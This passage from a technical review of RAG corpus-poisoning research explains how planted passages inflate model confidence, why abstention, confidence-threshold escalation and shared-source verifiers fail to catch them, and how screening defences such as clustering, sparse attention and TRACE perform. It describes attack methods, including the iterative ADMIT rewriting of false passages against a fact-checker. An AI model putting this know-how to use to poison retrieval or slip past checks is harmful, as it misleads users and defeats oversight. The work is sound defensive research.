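The first two passages raise entropy because they conflict with the model's original answer. With three passages, entropy falls back to its starting level, although most samples now give the false answer. With five, it is zero, lower than when the model assigned 90% probability to the correct answer.

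The mistake is to multiply by four for each passage. If one person wrote all five, the other four are predictable from the first and add no evidence about the stadium. The set should therefore count at most once, which leaves Old Trafford at 69% or higher. Even one factor of four may be too much, because an attacker who wants the model to answer "Wembley" would write the passage wherever the club played. If the prompt identified the attacker as the author, Old Trafford should stay at 90%, but prompts don't usually reveal who wrote a passage.

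Real models don't necessarily follow this arithmetic, but the earlier experiments with GPT-4 and PoisonedRAG show that the number of passages supporting a claim affects a model's answers. The experiments didn't measure confidence or compare five independent passages with five by the same author.

A method called REPLUG avoids compounding the evidence by having the model read each passage separately, then averaging the resulting answer probabilities. *URAG* found that higher accuracy generally came with lower uncertainty, but REPLUG was an exception, which the paper attributes to its reduced reliance on any single passage. In the stadium example, the model would give Wembley a probability of 31% after reading any one Wembley passage alone, so the average over five such passages would still be 31%. Averaging wouldn't help much if a single passage were enough to convince the model.

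### False passages and a more assertive tone

Users usually see the wording of an answer rather than its token probabilities. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested whether false passages make wrong answers sound more confident. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 49.

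For each question, Yigit-Sert took three passages from Wikipedia and had Llama 3.1 write three false ones. The models then answered with different mixtures of the two kinds. The override rate is the share of questions a model had answered correctly without retrieval but got wrong with the passages.

| False passages among the three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
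| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first row, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers (38%) even though all the passages came from Wikipedia, which makes the other rows harder to interpret. It lost 42 with three false passages, so the false passages account for a net increase of 14. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically selected Wikipedia passages may have been noisy or incomplete. An answer also counted as wrong if it failed to state the correct fact, so some of the 28 may have been vague rather than false.

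Yigit-Sert scored the tone of each response by hand, giving 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for definite. Confidence inflation is the average score of wrong answers given with false passages minus the average score of wrong answers given with clean passages. With three false passages, it was 1.61 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama 3.1. With one false passage among three, it was 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama 3.1.

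An increase of 1.6 is very large on a scale that only goes up to 2. The wrong answers given with clean passages must have averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them were hedged, while those given with false passages were mostly assertive. In one example, a model first said that a sword is more useful than a pen in a physical fight. After reading the false passages, it said the pen was more useful and praised its "versatility, adaptability, and ability to deliver precise strikes".

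This difference would matter to a user, but it doesn't show that the models became surer of the same wrong answers, because it compares different sets of errors. Many of the errors in the clean condition may have been admissions that the passages didn't settle the question. The false passages were also written under instructions to sound confident, and the models may have copied that tone along with the claim. The study suggests that users can lose a useful warning sign, but with only 100 questions, two models and hand-labelled tone, it's weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

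### Confidence under deliberate poisoning

Few researchers have measured how confident 2026 models are when retrieved passages are deliberately poisoned. Large tests of corrupted passages tend to focus on accuracy. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), for example, reports 52,500 evaluations of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with multiple-choice answers scored as right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% right without retrieval, 99% with clean documents and 27% with documents containing factual errors. These figures don't show whether the model was less confident when the documents contained errors.

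Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *When Context Bites*, using an older model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question in one condition and replaced two of them with PoisonedRAG passages in the other. The model was more confident with the planted text, even though three of the five passages were still genuine. Its answers had a higher average token probability, and ten samples agreed more closely. Its attention also concentrated on the planted passages, which fits the earlier evidence that models copy answers from the prompt.

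Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence", but part of it could come from how plainly the poisoned passages state the answer. Their questions combine facts from more than one article, so the model has to assemble the answer from genuine passages, whereas a PoisonedRAG passage states its answer outright. The model may be more confident because it has less to work out. If so, a true passage that stated the answer just as plainly might have a similar effect. Ren and colleagues also did not compare the poisoned answers with closed-book ones. The results of Soudani and colleagues suggest that uncertainty would usually be lower with poisoned passages than without retrieval, but that is an inference from different models and questions.

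In the thesis by He, a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answered questions in the poisoned building-regulations system and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It did this first with a clean collection and then with five planted passages for each of 75 questions. The results cover all 150 questions, including the 75 that had no planted passages.

| | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
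|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 91% | 62% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Stated confidence fell slightly here, while accuracy fell much further. The model gave its top rating less often after the poisoning, so it did respond to the planted text to some extent. On the thesis's scale, where a rating of 5 counts as 100%, 4 as 75% and 3 as 50%, average confidence fell only from about 98% to 93%. The ratings also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Half the questions had no planted passages, so the effect on the targeted half was probably larger than the overall figures.

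The wording of the answers changed little as well. In another comparison from the thesis, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points. Wrong answers were at least as assertive as right ones, though this part of the comparison included only 16 wrong answers. Similarly, in research on a training method called NOVA, contradictory passages left models' stated confidence almost unchanged.

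*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) provides related evidence from models that choose actions rather than answer questions. It tested eight combinations of model and injected text. On tasks the models had got right without the attack, the injected text lowered the probability of the correct action in 87% to 99% of cases. But when a model switched to a wrong action, it often assigned that action a high probability. The expected calibration error under attack ranged from 7 to 53 percentage points and was above 38 in six of the eight combinations.

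## Why abstention, escalation and verification fail to trigger

When a planted passage succeeds, the model returns a false answer with high confidence and a source to cite. Abstention, escalation and verification can miss the error because each depends on something the passage can change. A model told to abstain when it can't find an answer usually looks for one in the retrieved text. An escalation rule compares a confidence score with a threshold, and most verifiers compare the answer with the same text the model read. If the passage supports the false answer and raises the model's confidence in it, that answer can pass all three checks.

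### Abstention and sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, wanted to separate two causes of wrong answers in RAG. Either retrieval fails to supply the answer, or the model misuses what it receives. They say that a question *Q* has sufficient context *C* if and only if

$$\exists\, A' \text{ such that } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C.$$

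Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question on 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs. This check doesn't require the correct answer, so a live system could run it.

Retrieval made the models abstain less. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, because the paper gives the same 100% for Gemini on that set. Much of the fall was desirable, because the answers to FreshQA's questions change over time, which makes it sensible to decline to answer from memory, and 77% of the retrieved contexts were sufficient to answer the question.

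The 115 labelled pairs give a clearer picture, although the groups are small (63 sufficient contexts and 52 insufficient ones).

| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
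| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained far more often when the context didn't contain an answer, though they still gave many wrong answers. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's own account of the research, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval had failed. Those questions may be harder, so the context probably didn't cause the whole increase.

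A planted passage moves a question from the insufficient group to the sufficient one. Context counts as sufficient if it contains a plausible answer, which Joren and colleagues state need not be factually correct. For a question about someone's birthplace, any location would do. A passage saying that Manchester United play at Wembley therefore makes the context sufficient. In their own data, with no attacker involved, the rater labelled a context sufficient even though a source gave a different answer from the reference.

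The check was built to catch retrieval misses, but it might also catch some poisoning, because it counts contradictory contexts as insufficient. A context with one passage naming Wembley and several naming Old Trafford should fail. But a CorruptRAG passage says that the sources naming Old Trafford are out of date, and a rater might then treat the contradiction as resolved. A cheaper rater in the same study would miss some contradictions because it splits long contexts into 1,600-token pieces and labels the whole context sufficient if any one piece is.

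Joren and colleagues found that models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some answers came from knowledge the models had learned in training, and some questions had only two possible answers. The researchers therefore did not recommend abstaining on every insufficient context. Instead, they trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its answer. The system abstains when the predicted chance of a correct answer falls below a threshold.

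Using the sufficiency label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma on Musique, whose questions each combine two to four facts, the regression gave the label no weight, so accuracy didn't improve. The researchers didn't test planted passages. If a false passage makes the context sufficient and also raises confidence, both inputs favour answering.

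The researchers also tried training models to abstain. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. Before training, the model abstained on 11.8% of test questions and got 59.4% wrong. Afterwards it abstained on 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong. Fine-tuning on the original answers alone had eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples helped a little, but not enough to offset the harm from fine-tuning. Llama 3.1, trained on the same kind of mixture, abstained on 38.8% and got 36.2% wrong. They warn that training was unstable and that different checkpoints behaved very differently. Even in Llama's case, the training teaches the model to abstain when the context lacks an answer, whereas a planted passage supplies one.

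### Missing answers and false ones

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the two situations using the same questions. In one condition, each model received five passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. In the other, one of the five was a genuine passage in which Setiawan had replaced the answer with a false one. Setiawan prompted each model to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The table shows how often each model answered anyway.

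| Model | Natural Questions: answer missing | Natural Questions: false answer | HotpotQA: answer missing | HotpotQA: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The abstention instruction worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing. When the context contained a false answer, the models still answered 41.6% of questions on average. Of those answers, 63% gave the planted name and only 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient only lowered the answer rate to 37.8%. It also made them abstain more often on questions they could answer from a mixture of useful and useless passages.

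HotpotQA questions need several facts, so a swapped name can clash with the other facts. Setiawan suggests that the models detected this inconsistency in the text without identifying the fact as false. A passage written from scratch would have fewer such clashes.

The models still abstained on more than half the questions with a false answer, but this doesn't show that they detected the falsehood. They may have abstained more because they had little evidence for any answer. In the conditions with true answers, at least three of the five passages contained the answer, often because Setiawan repeated the same passage. No condition had a single true passage among four useless ones, which might have led to just as many abstentions.

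The models also got only 12% of these questions right without passages, so they usually had no correct answer to compare with the false passage. A larger model that can answer without passages is more likely to detect the conflict, although many of the larger models in earlier experiments still followed the passage.

Abstention can be a poor warning of an attack even when it becomes more common. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested retrieved text that someone had tampered with before it reached the model. An earlier version of the paper proposed abstention as an easy way to detect tampering, but the paper now withdraws that proposal. The model abstained more often as the amount of false text grew, but 57.6% of the replies that adopted the falsehood also contained an abstention, so the user still saw the false claim. The model also abstained every time the retrieved text was merely irrelevant,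 so an operator watching the abstention rate couldn't tell an attack from a bad search.

### Escalation with a confidence threshold

Escalation from a small model *S* to a larger model *L* is called a cascade. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual rule for a confidence threshold τ:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{conf}_S(x) > \tau,\\ L(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

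Suppose a cascade passes a question to a larger model when the small model's confidence is below a threshold τ of 0.8. The small model retrieves nothing useful for a question about a stadium and answers "Old Trafford" with a confidence of 0.55, so the cascade passes the question on. If an attacker then plants several passages that name Wembley, the small model answers "Wembley" at 0.95, and the cascade returns that answer. The larger model might have answered correctly, but it never receives the question.

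Raising the confidence threshold to block poisoned answers removes less confident answers first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 20 of the answers are poisoned and have a confidence of 0.95. Of the other 980, 300 have a confidence of 0.97, 400 have 0.90, 200 have 0.82 and 80 have 0.55. Assume the scores for these 980 are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers at 0.90 are right.

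| Threshold | Questions escalated | Of these, already answered correctly | Ordinary errors returned | Poisoned answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 44 | 85 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 280 | 208 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.92 | 680 | 568 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.96 | 700 | 568 | 9 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 escalates 600 more questions, none of them poisoned. The small model had answered 524 of these correctly. Ordinary errors fall from 85 to 9, so the stricter rule looks better in any test without an attack. But the same poisoned answers now make up 6% of what the small model returns, up from 2%. Only a threshold above 0.95 catches them, and an attack that produced a confidence of 0.98 would get past that too.

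The same happens if the system abstains below the threshold instead of escalating. The guarantee for a threshold chosen on clean data holds only for questions and passages like those in that data, and planted passages are not like them.

The ratings in He's building-regulations study allow a rough check of the example. Escalating every answer the model rated below 5 out of 5 would have escalated 25% of answers after the poisoning, up from 5% before, but the error rate among the remaining answers would still have risen from 9% to 38%.

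Escalating a question to a larger model doesn't help much if that model reads the same planted passages, since more capable models weren't reliably safer in the one-passage attacks. A human reviewer who only checks that the cited passage says Wembley would approve the answer too, but probably wouldn't after looking up the club elsewhere.

An attacker can't change a confidence score measured before retrieval, so a system could use closed-book confidence to decide which questions to answer from memory. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested this on Natural Questions under coordinated poisoning. Filtering the passages gave 21.6% accuracy. When the system was told which questions the model knew and answered those without retrieval, accuracy rose to 28.2%. When it used closed-book scores to guess which ones the model knew, accuracy was only 21.8% with token probability and 21.9% with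 agreement among five samples. Average token probability was lower for questions the model knew than for those it didn't. This was a single run, but it shows that a score attackers can't change can still be too weak to identify which questions the model knows.

Attackers can also lower a model's confidence. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes a pattern around the edge of an image that makes a small model less certain, so the cascade sends more questions to the expensive model and the operator's costs rise. A poisoned passage instead saves the operator money while making the answers worse.

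### Verifiers that read the same passages

Many groundedness checks use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. If the only passage about the stadium names Wembley, the entailment model should assign a high probability of support to that answer, which is grounded but incorrect.

When the prompt also holds true passages, the result depends on how the system combines the scores. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) counts support from the passages and ignores contradiction when it verifies an answer, because its entailment model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to merely unrelated text. Counting contradictions would have penalised harmless passages. Under this rule, four passages naming Old Trafford would not lower the score that the Wembley passage gives the false answer. The system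 relies on a separate poison detector for that problem.

A stricter checker can stop an attack by refusing most queries. In He's thesis, one defence withheld an answer if an entailment model couldn't confirm it from the cited evidence. Configurations with this check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries, which kept the attack success rate low. They also withheld so many correct answers that accuracy on the clean collection fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the checker never returned a contradiction, only a failure to confirm the answer. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a verifier detects poison unless its refusal rate is also known.

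Citation checks can be weaker still, since some only confirm that a source exists. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested two commercial RAG systems on unpoisoned documents, collecting 3,000 answers from each. Excluding questions designed to have no answer in the documents, CustomGPT.ai got 64 wrong and Gemini 70. CustomGPT.ai cited sources in 98% of its wrong answers, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved text attached. A rule that blocks answers without sources would have caught almost none of these errors.

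*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in a system that answers questions about public companies. Its validator checks that every cited item exists and that every number in the answer matches a computed note. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, the system gave AMD's figures under NVIDIA's name. The answer passed because the figures, which came from a sample file, matched the notes.

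The researchers then changed one figure in the evidence the model read. They compared two checks of its answers, one against the altered evidence and the other against the original passage.

| Model | Errors caught using the same evidence | Errors caught using the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 90% |

The shared-evidence check presumably caught answers that didn't match even the altered figure, such as those with arithmetic mistakes. It could not detect the error when the model used the false figure correctly. The researchers call the experiment an upper bound because the independent check had access to a source known to be right, which a real verifier would first have to find.

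Sampling the model repeatedly didn't reveal the change either. Mistral's accuracy fell from 50% to zero, while agreement among its samples stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. A strict agreement threshold might have rejected many of these answers, but it would have rejected about as many before the change, when half of the answers were right.

Majority voting can strengthen an attack when the model usually follows the poisoned passage. Suppose every answer is either Old Trafford or Wembley, and the poisoned prompt leads to Wembley in 70% of samples. With 11 independent samples, Wembley wins the vote 92% of the time. Voting helps when the model usually resists the passage. If the prompt leads to Wembley in only 30% of samples, Wembley wins 8% of the time.

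A second model has different weights and may know something the first doesn't, but it often reads the same text. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a limit for this situation. Let α be the share of claims that are false and *c* the share of those false claims that every critic of a given kind misses. However many such critics the system adds,

$$\text{remaining error} \ge \alpha c.$$

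If 10% of answers are false and the critics all miss the same 60% of those (*c* = 0.6) because they trust the same planted passages, at least 6% of answers will be false and approved. Lowering *c* requires something new, such as another source, a tool, a human expert or a second model that resists some of the planted passages. The formula can't be used to work out how large *c* is in a real system.

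### Verifiers with their own sources

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) measured how much a new model helps compared with a new source. It tested AI agents that propose actions using data that may be stale or faulty. Two checks had to approve each proposal, and the table shows how often both approved an unsafe proposal.

| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
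| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models that both read it approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals, but only 7.3% when one of them used the independent source. When all the sources were faulty, even two models with separate sources approved 41.4%. These faults were accidental, but an attacker who can write to both sources would create the same situation on purpose, and could make the two sources agree.

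It can be hard to tell whether two checks are independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose operators computed each published count in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two methods agreed on seven counts, but three were wrong, one more than four times too high. Both programs had imported the same list of definitions, which contained a misreading of the original catalogue. In a RAG system, two retrievers that search the same poisoned corpus have the same weakness, however different their designs.

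*SoK* (2026), an overview of agentic retrieval, describes agents that draft an answer, split it into claims and search again for evidence for each one before they respond. This roughly doubles the user's wait, and it can't correct a claim if the corpus doesn't contain the correct information. If the corpus is poisoned, the second search may even favour the attacker, because a search for evidence that "Manchester United play at Wembley" is closer in wording to the planted passage than the original question was.

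### Attacks on fact-checking systems

Automated fact-checkers seem a natural choice for an independent check because they are built to judge claims against evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that most research on them assumes an unpoisoned corpus. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *ADMIT*. They attacked systems that retrieve passages about a claim, label it supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and give an explanation.

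The attacker in this study can't query the target system, so it tests false passages on its own fact-checker. An attacking model collects genuine passages that oppose its goal, adds a false one it has written, and runs the fact-checker on the mixture. If the verdict doesn't change, the model revises the false passage and tries again. In a trial on 100 claims, 65 false passages changed this fact-checker's verdict within five attempts, at an average cost of about one cent each.

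In one example, the attacker started from the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The fact-checker rejected a flat statement of this claim, and the attacker used its rejections to revise the passage. The fact-checker accepted a version that conceded Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but called The Hague the "de facto capital" because the government sits there.

The table shows how often the attack reversed the verdict when the fact-checker retrieved ten passages. The first figure is for one planted passage per claim and the second for five. Verdicts that changed to "not enough information" don't count as successes.

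| Fact-checking model | General claims (FEVER) | Health (HealthVer) | Science (SciFact) | Climate (Climate-FEVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% / 73% | 43% / 76% | 54% / 85% | 57% / 76% |
| GPT-4o | 44% / 63% | 21% / 59% | 48% / 82% | 40% / 67% |
| o1-mini | 50% / 59% | 40% / 64% | 46% / 66% | 55% / 61% |

These models are now old, and each figure comes from 100 claims. The fact-checkers also judged the text without details like the publisher and date, which a working service could use. Still, at least half of the retrieved passages were genuine in every case, so the fact-checkers usually had material they could use to reject the false one.

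The attack worked less well on claims that the model already judged correctly without retrieval. It succeeded on 52% of FEVER claims where the model's verdict without retrieval, its verdict with clean passages and the reference label all agreed. It succeeded on 75% where the model's two verdicts differed, and on 98% where both verdicts and the label were "not enough information". A cautious fact-checker should withhold judgement on that last group, but the planted passages nearly always made the model give a definite verdict.

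The researchers report that in 100% of successful attacks, the model's explanation supported the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation. But they also say that models sometimes hedged or expressed doubt about the evidence while giving the false verdict, so the 100% figure is probably too high. A system that acts only on the verdict would ignore these hedges anyway.

Wu and colleagues found that fact-checking agents were also vulnerable when they could reword their queries, search the corpus several times and reflect on what they found. Attacks succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with the fewest planted passages and 88% to 94% of the time with the most. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents' tendency to settle on a confident answer when the evidence conflicts. The agents also kept searching the same poisoned corpus, so each new search could bring back more of the attacker's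 text.

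## Screening passages before the model reads them

Abstention, escalation and verification all act after the model has read the planted passage. Screening acts earlier and is meant to keep the passage out of the prompt, or at least limit its effect there. A screen can fail by letting a planted passage through or by removing a genuine passage that the model needed.

### Unusual text

A perplexity filter examines one passage at a time. A small language model such as GPT-2 estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it. For a passage *T* with *n* tokens,

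$$\mathrm{PPL}(T) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

An operator can screen retrieved passages by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random-looking characters tuned to a retriever score far higher. The operator measures the perplexity of some genuine passages, sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed, and drops any retrieved passage above it.

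The filter fails when the planted text reads normally. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried a threshold of this kind on PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions, and it missed every one. Planted passages looked more suspicious than genuine ones in 77% of comparisons (an AUROC of 0.77). The same filter missed only 6% of the planted medical passages that they generated from a template. A filter that works on one set of planted text may therefore fail on text from another generator.

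*RAGuard*, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), adds two more tests. One compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are, and the other measures how similar the passage is to the question. In Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementation, the filter had an AUROC of 0.95 and missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages. Much of that performance came from detecting how the benchmark was constructed. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one trace of how PoisonedRAG's code assembles its text, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but the AUROC fell to 0.76 and the filter missed 76%.

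### Duplicates and clusters

Removing exact duplicates does not catch PoisonedRAG's reworded passages, so clustering is used to find passages that are similar but not identical. An attacker who plants five passages for one question makes the same claim five times, so the passages' embeddings tend to lie close together.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups. The algorithm assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The filter treats the tighter group as suspect. Because k-means produces two groups even when no passage is poisoned, a second test measures how much wording the passages in a group share, and the filter keeps a group with little overlap. A later stage uses the model's own knowledge, but the table shows the clustering stage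 alone, with Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the attack success rate without and then with the filter.

| Planted passages per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% → 6% | 99% → 6% | 97% → 7% |
| 4 | 98% → 19% | 97% → 12% | 96% → 18% |
| 3 | 97% → 3% | 94% → 3% | 94% → 7% |
| 2 | 93% → 2% | 94% → 2% | 93% → 6% |
| 1 | 73% → 50% | 81% → 47% | 70% → 47% |

On clean questions, accuracy fell from 71% to 65% on Natural Questions and changed by no more than two points on the other sets.

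A newer filter by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and lets the number of clusters vary. It sets the distance at which passages count as close separately for each question. It then scores each cluster *C* of three or more passages:

$$S(C) = \cos(q,\mu)\times\ln(|C|+1)\times\frac{1}{\sigma},$$

where *q* is the question's embedding, *μ* is the cluster's centre and *σ* is the average distance of its passages from that centre. A cluster scores high if it is relevant, large and tight. With made-up values, five Wembley passages with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.25 score 5.7, while three match reports with a relevance of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5 score 1.7. The filter deletes the top-scoring cluster and passes on the rest.

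With five planted passages per question and GPT-4o, the results were:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without → with GuardRAG | 40% → 0% | 30% → 8% | 23% → 2% |
| Accuracy under attack without → with GuardRAG | 63% → 86% | 73% → 84% | 70% → 88% |
| Genuine passages removed | 6% | 3% | 10% |

The filter can remove correct passages when they agree with each other. On unpoisoned retrieval, accuracy with the filter was 90%, and it didn't change when Jiao and colleagues added near-copies of correct passages. When they added correct passages that said the same thing in different words, the filter removed 36% of the genuine passages and accuracy dropped to 72%. Several encyclopedias that describe Old Trafford in similar terms form the kind of cluster that the rule deletes.

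### When there is only one planted passage

A single Wembley passage has no other planted passages to cluster with, and its wording won't stand out either if a capable language model wrote it. GuardRAG never scores a group smaller than three. TrustRAG's clustering stage cut attack success by 87 to 92 points against two planted passages, but by only 23 to 34 points against one. With GPT-4o, one-passage attack success fell only from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 46% on HotpotQA, and it didn't change on MS-MARCO. This is a problem for defenders because CorruptRAG, AuthChain and most later attacks need only one passage.

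Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, designed a defence with this case in mind. It removes nothing. Normally, a language model processes each token using all the tokens before it, so a genuine passage that follows the Wembley passage in the prompt gets processed partly in its light. Their method, SDAG, blocks that route. For a token at position *r* and another at position *c*,

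$$A_{r,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le r \text{ and the two tokens are not in different passages,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the model can use token *c* when processing token *r* only if *A* is 1. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still draw on all of them.

The researchers compared SDAG with ordinary attention and with RAGDefender, another clustering filter, using the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five passages, one of which was planted.

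| | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary attention | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Attack success, RAGDefender | 70% | 43% | 33% |
| Attack success, SDAG | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| Accuracy, ordinary attention | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| Accuracy, RAGDefender | 10% | 49% | 28% |
| Accuracy, SDAG | 23% | 69% | 37% |

RAGDefender lowered accuracy on all three datasets, which suggests that it often discarded genuine passages. It did much better when it had ten passages to compare, and it did better than SDAG once two passages were planted. On HotpotQA, with two planted passages among five, the attack success rate was 77% without a defence, 63% with SDAG, 32% with RAGDefender and 28% with both.

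Dekel and colleagues also tested whether passages affect each other this way. They let the model process all the passages together, then hid everything except its internal representation of one genuine passage. The model was less likely to produce the right answer from that representation if it had used ordinary attention. So part of the harm from a planted passage seems to come from changing how the model represents the genuine ones.

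SDAG moderately reduces accuracy on clean questions. When the models received only the genuine supporting passages for HotpotQA questions, SDAG lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. Brief fine-tuning on 1,000 questions raised accuracy to 92%, 79% and 80%. The ordinary-attention models had no such training, so Llama's gain may owe more to training on HotpotQA than to the new attention pattern. SDAG also requires control of the model's attention, so a company can't use it with models it can reach only through an API. The planted passage also stays in the prompt, and SDAG gives no warning when the model follows it, as happened on 17% to 41% of these questions.

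Attention can also help screen passages. Ren and colleagues found that a model's attention concentrates on planted passages, and the AV Filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) uses attention to find and remove passages with outsized influence. The paper describes the filter's false-alarm rate as low, but Kumar and Sahaym list its reported rates as 5% to 45%.

### Tracing an answer to its source

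In June 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, proposed a test called TRACE that looks for the attacker's answer before the model gives it. It measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards a fixed opening *y*, "Yes, the answer is:":

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ln P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr\rVert_2.$$

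Here *x* stands for the tokens' embeddings. The influence is large if a small change to a token's embedding would make the opening much more or less likely.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each of the five retrieved passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in at least four passages. Then it repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of the opening. If the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages, it raises an alarm. Five planted passages would probably yield "Wembley" both times.

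With these settings, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones, averaged over three small open models and three question sets. In 81% of the poisoned cases, it also identified at least part of the target answer. A stricter setting lowered false alarms to about 8%. Like clustering, though, TRACE can mistake agreement among genuine passages for poisoning. On 17 clean questions where at least three genuine passages directly supported the right answer, it raised an alarm 39% of the time, and in most of those cases it flagged the right answer. A single planted passage can't produce the recurrence TRACE looks for, and Chen and colleagues put that case outside its scope.

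With TRACE's 13% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions were poisoned, TRACE would flag 88 of them and about 1,300 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. The researchers therefore recommend using it as a first screen whose alarms lead to further checks, not to block answers by itself.

Tracing can also start from a wrong answer. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a user reports the answer through a feedback button, and the system, RAGForensics, searches the corpus for the passages responsible. This helps with cleanup, but only after someone notices the error, and users have little reason to check a confident answer with a citation.

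### Results outside the benchmarks

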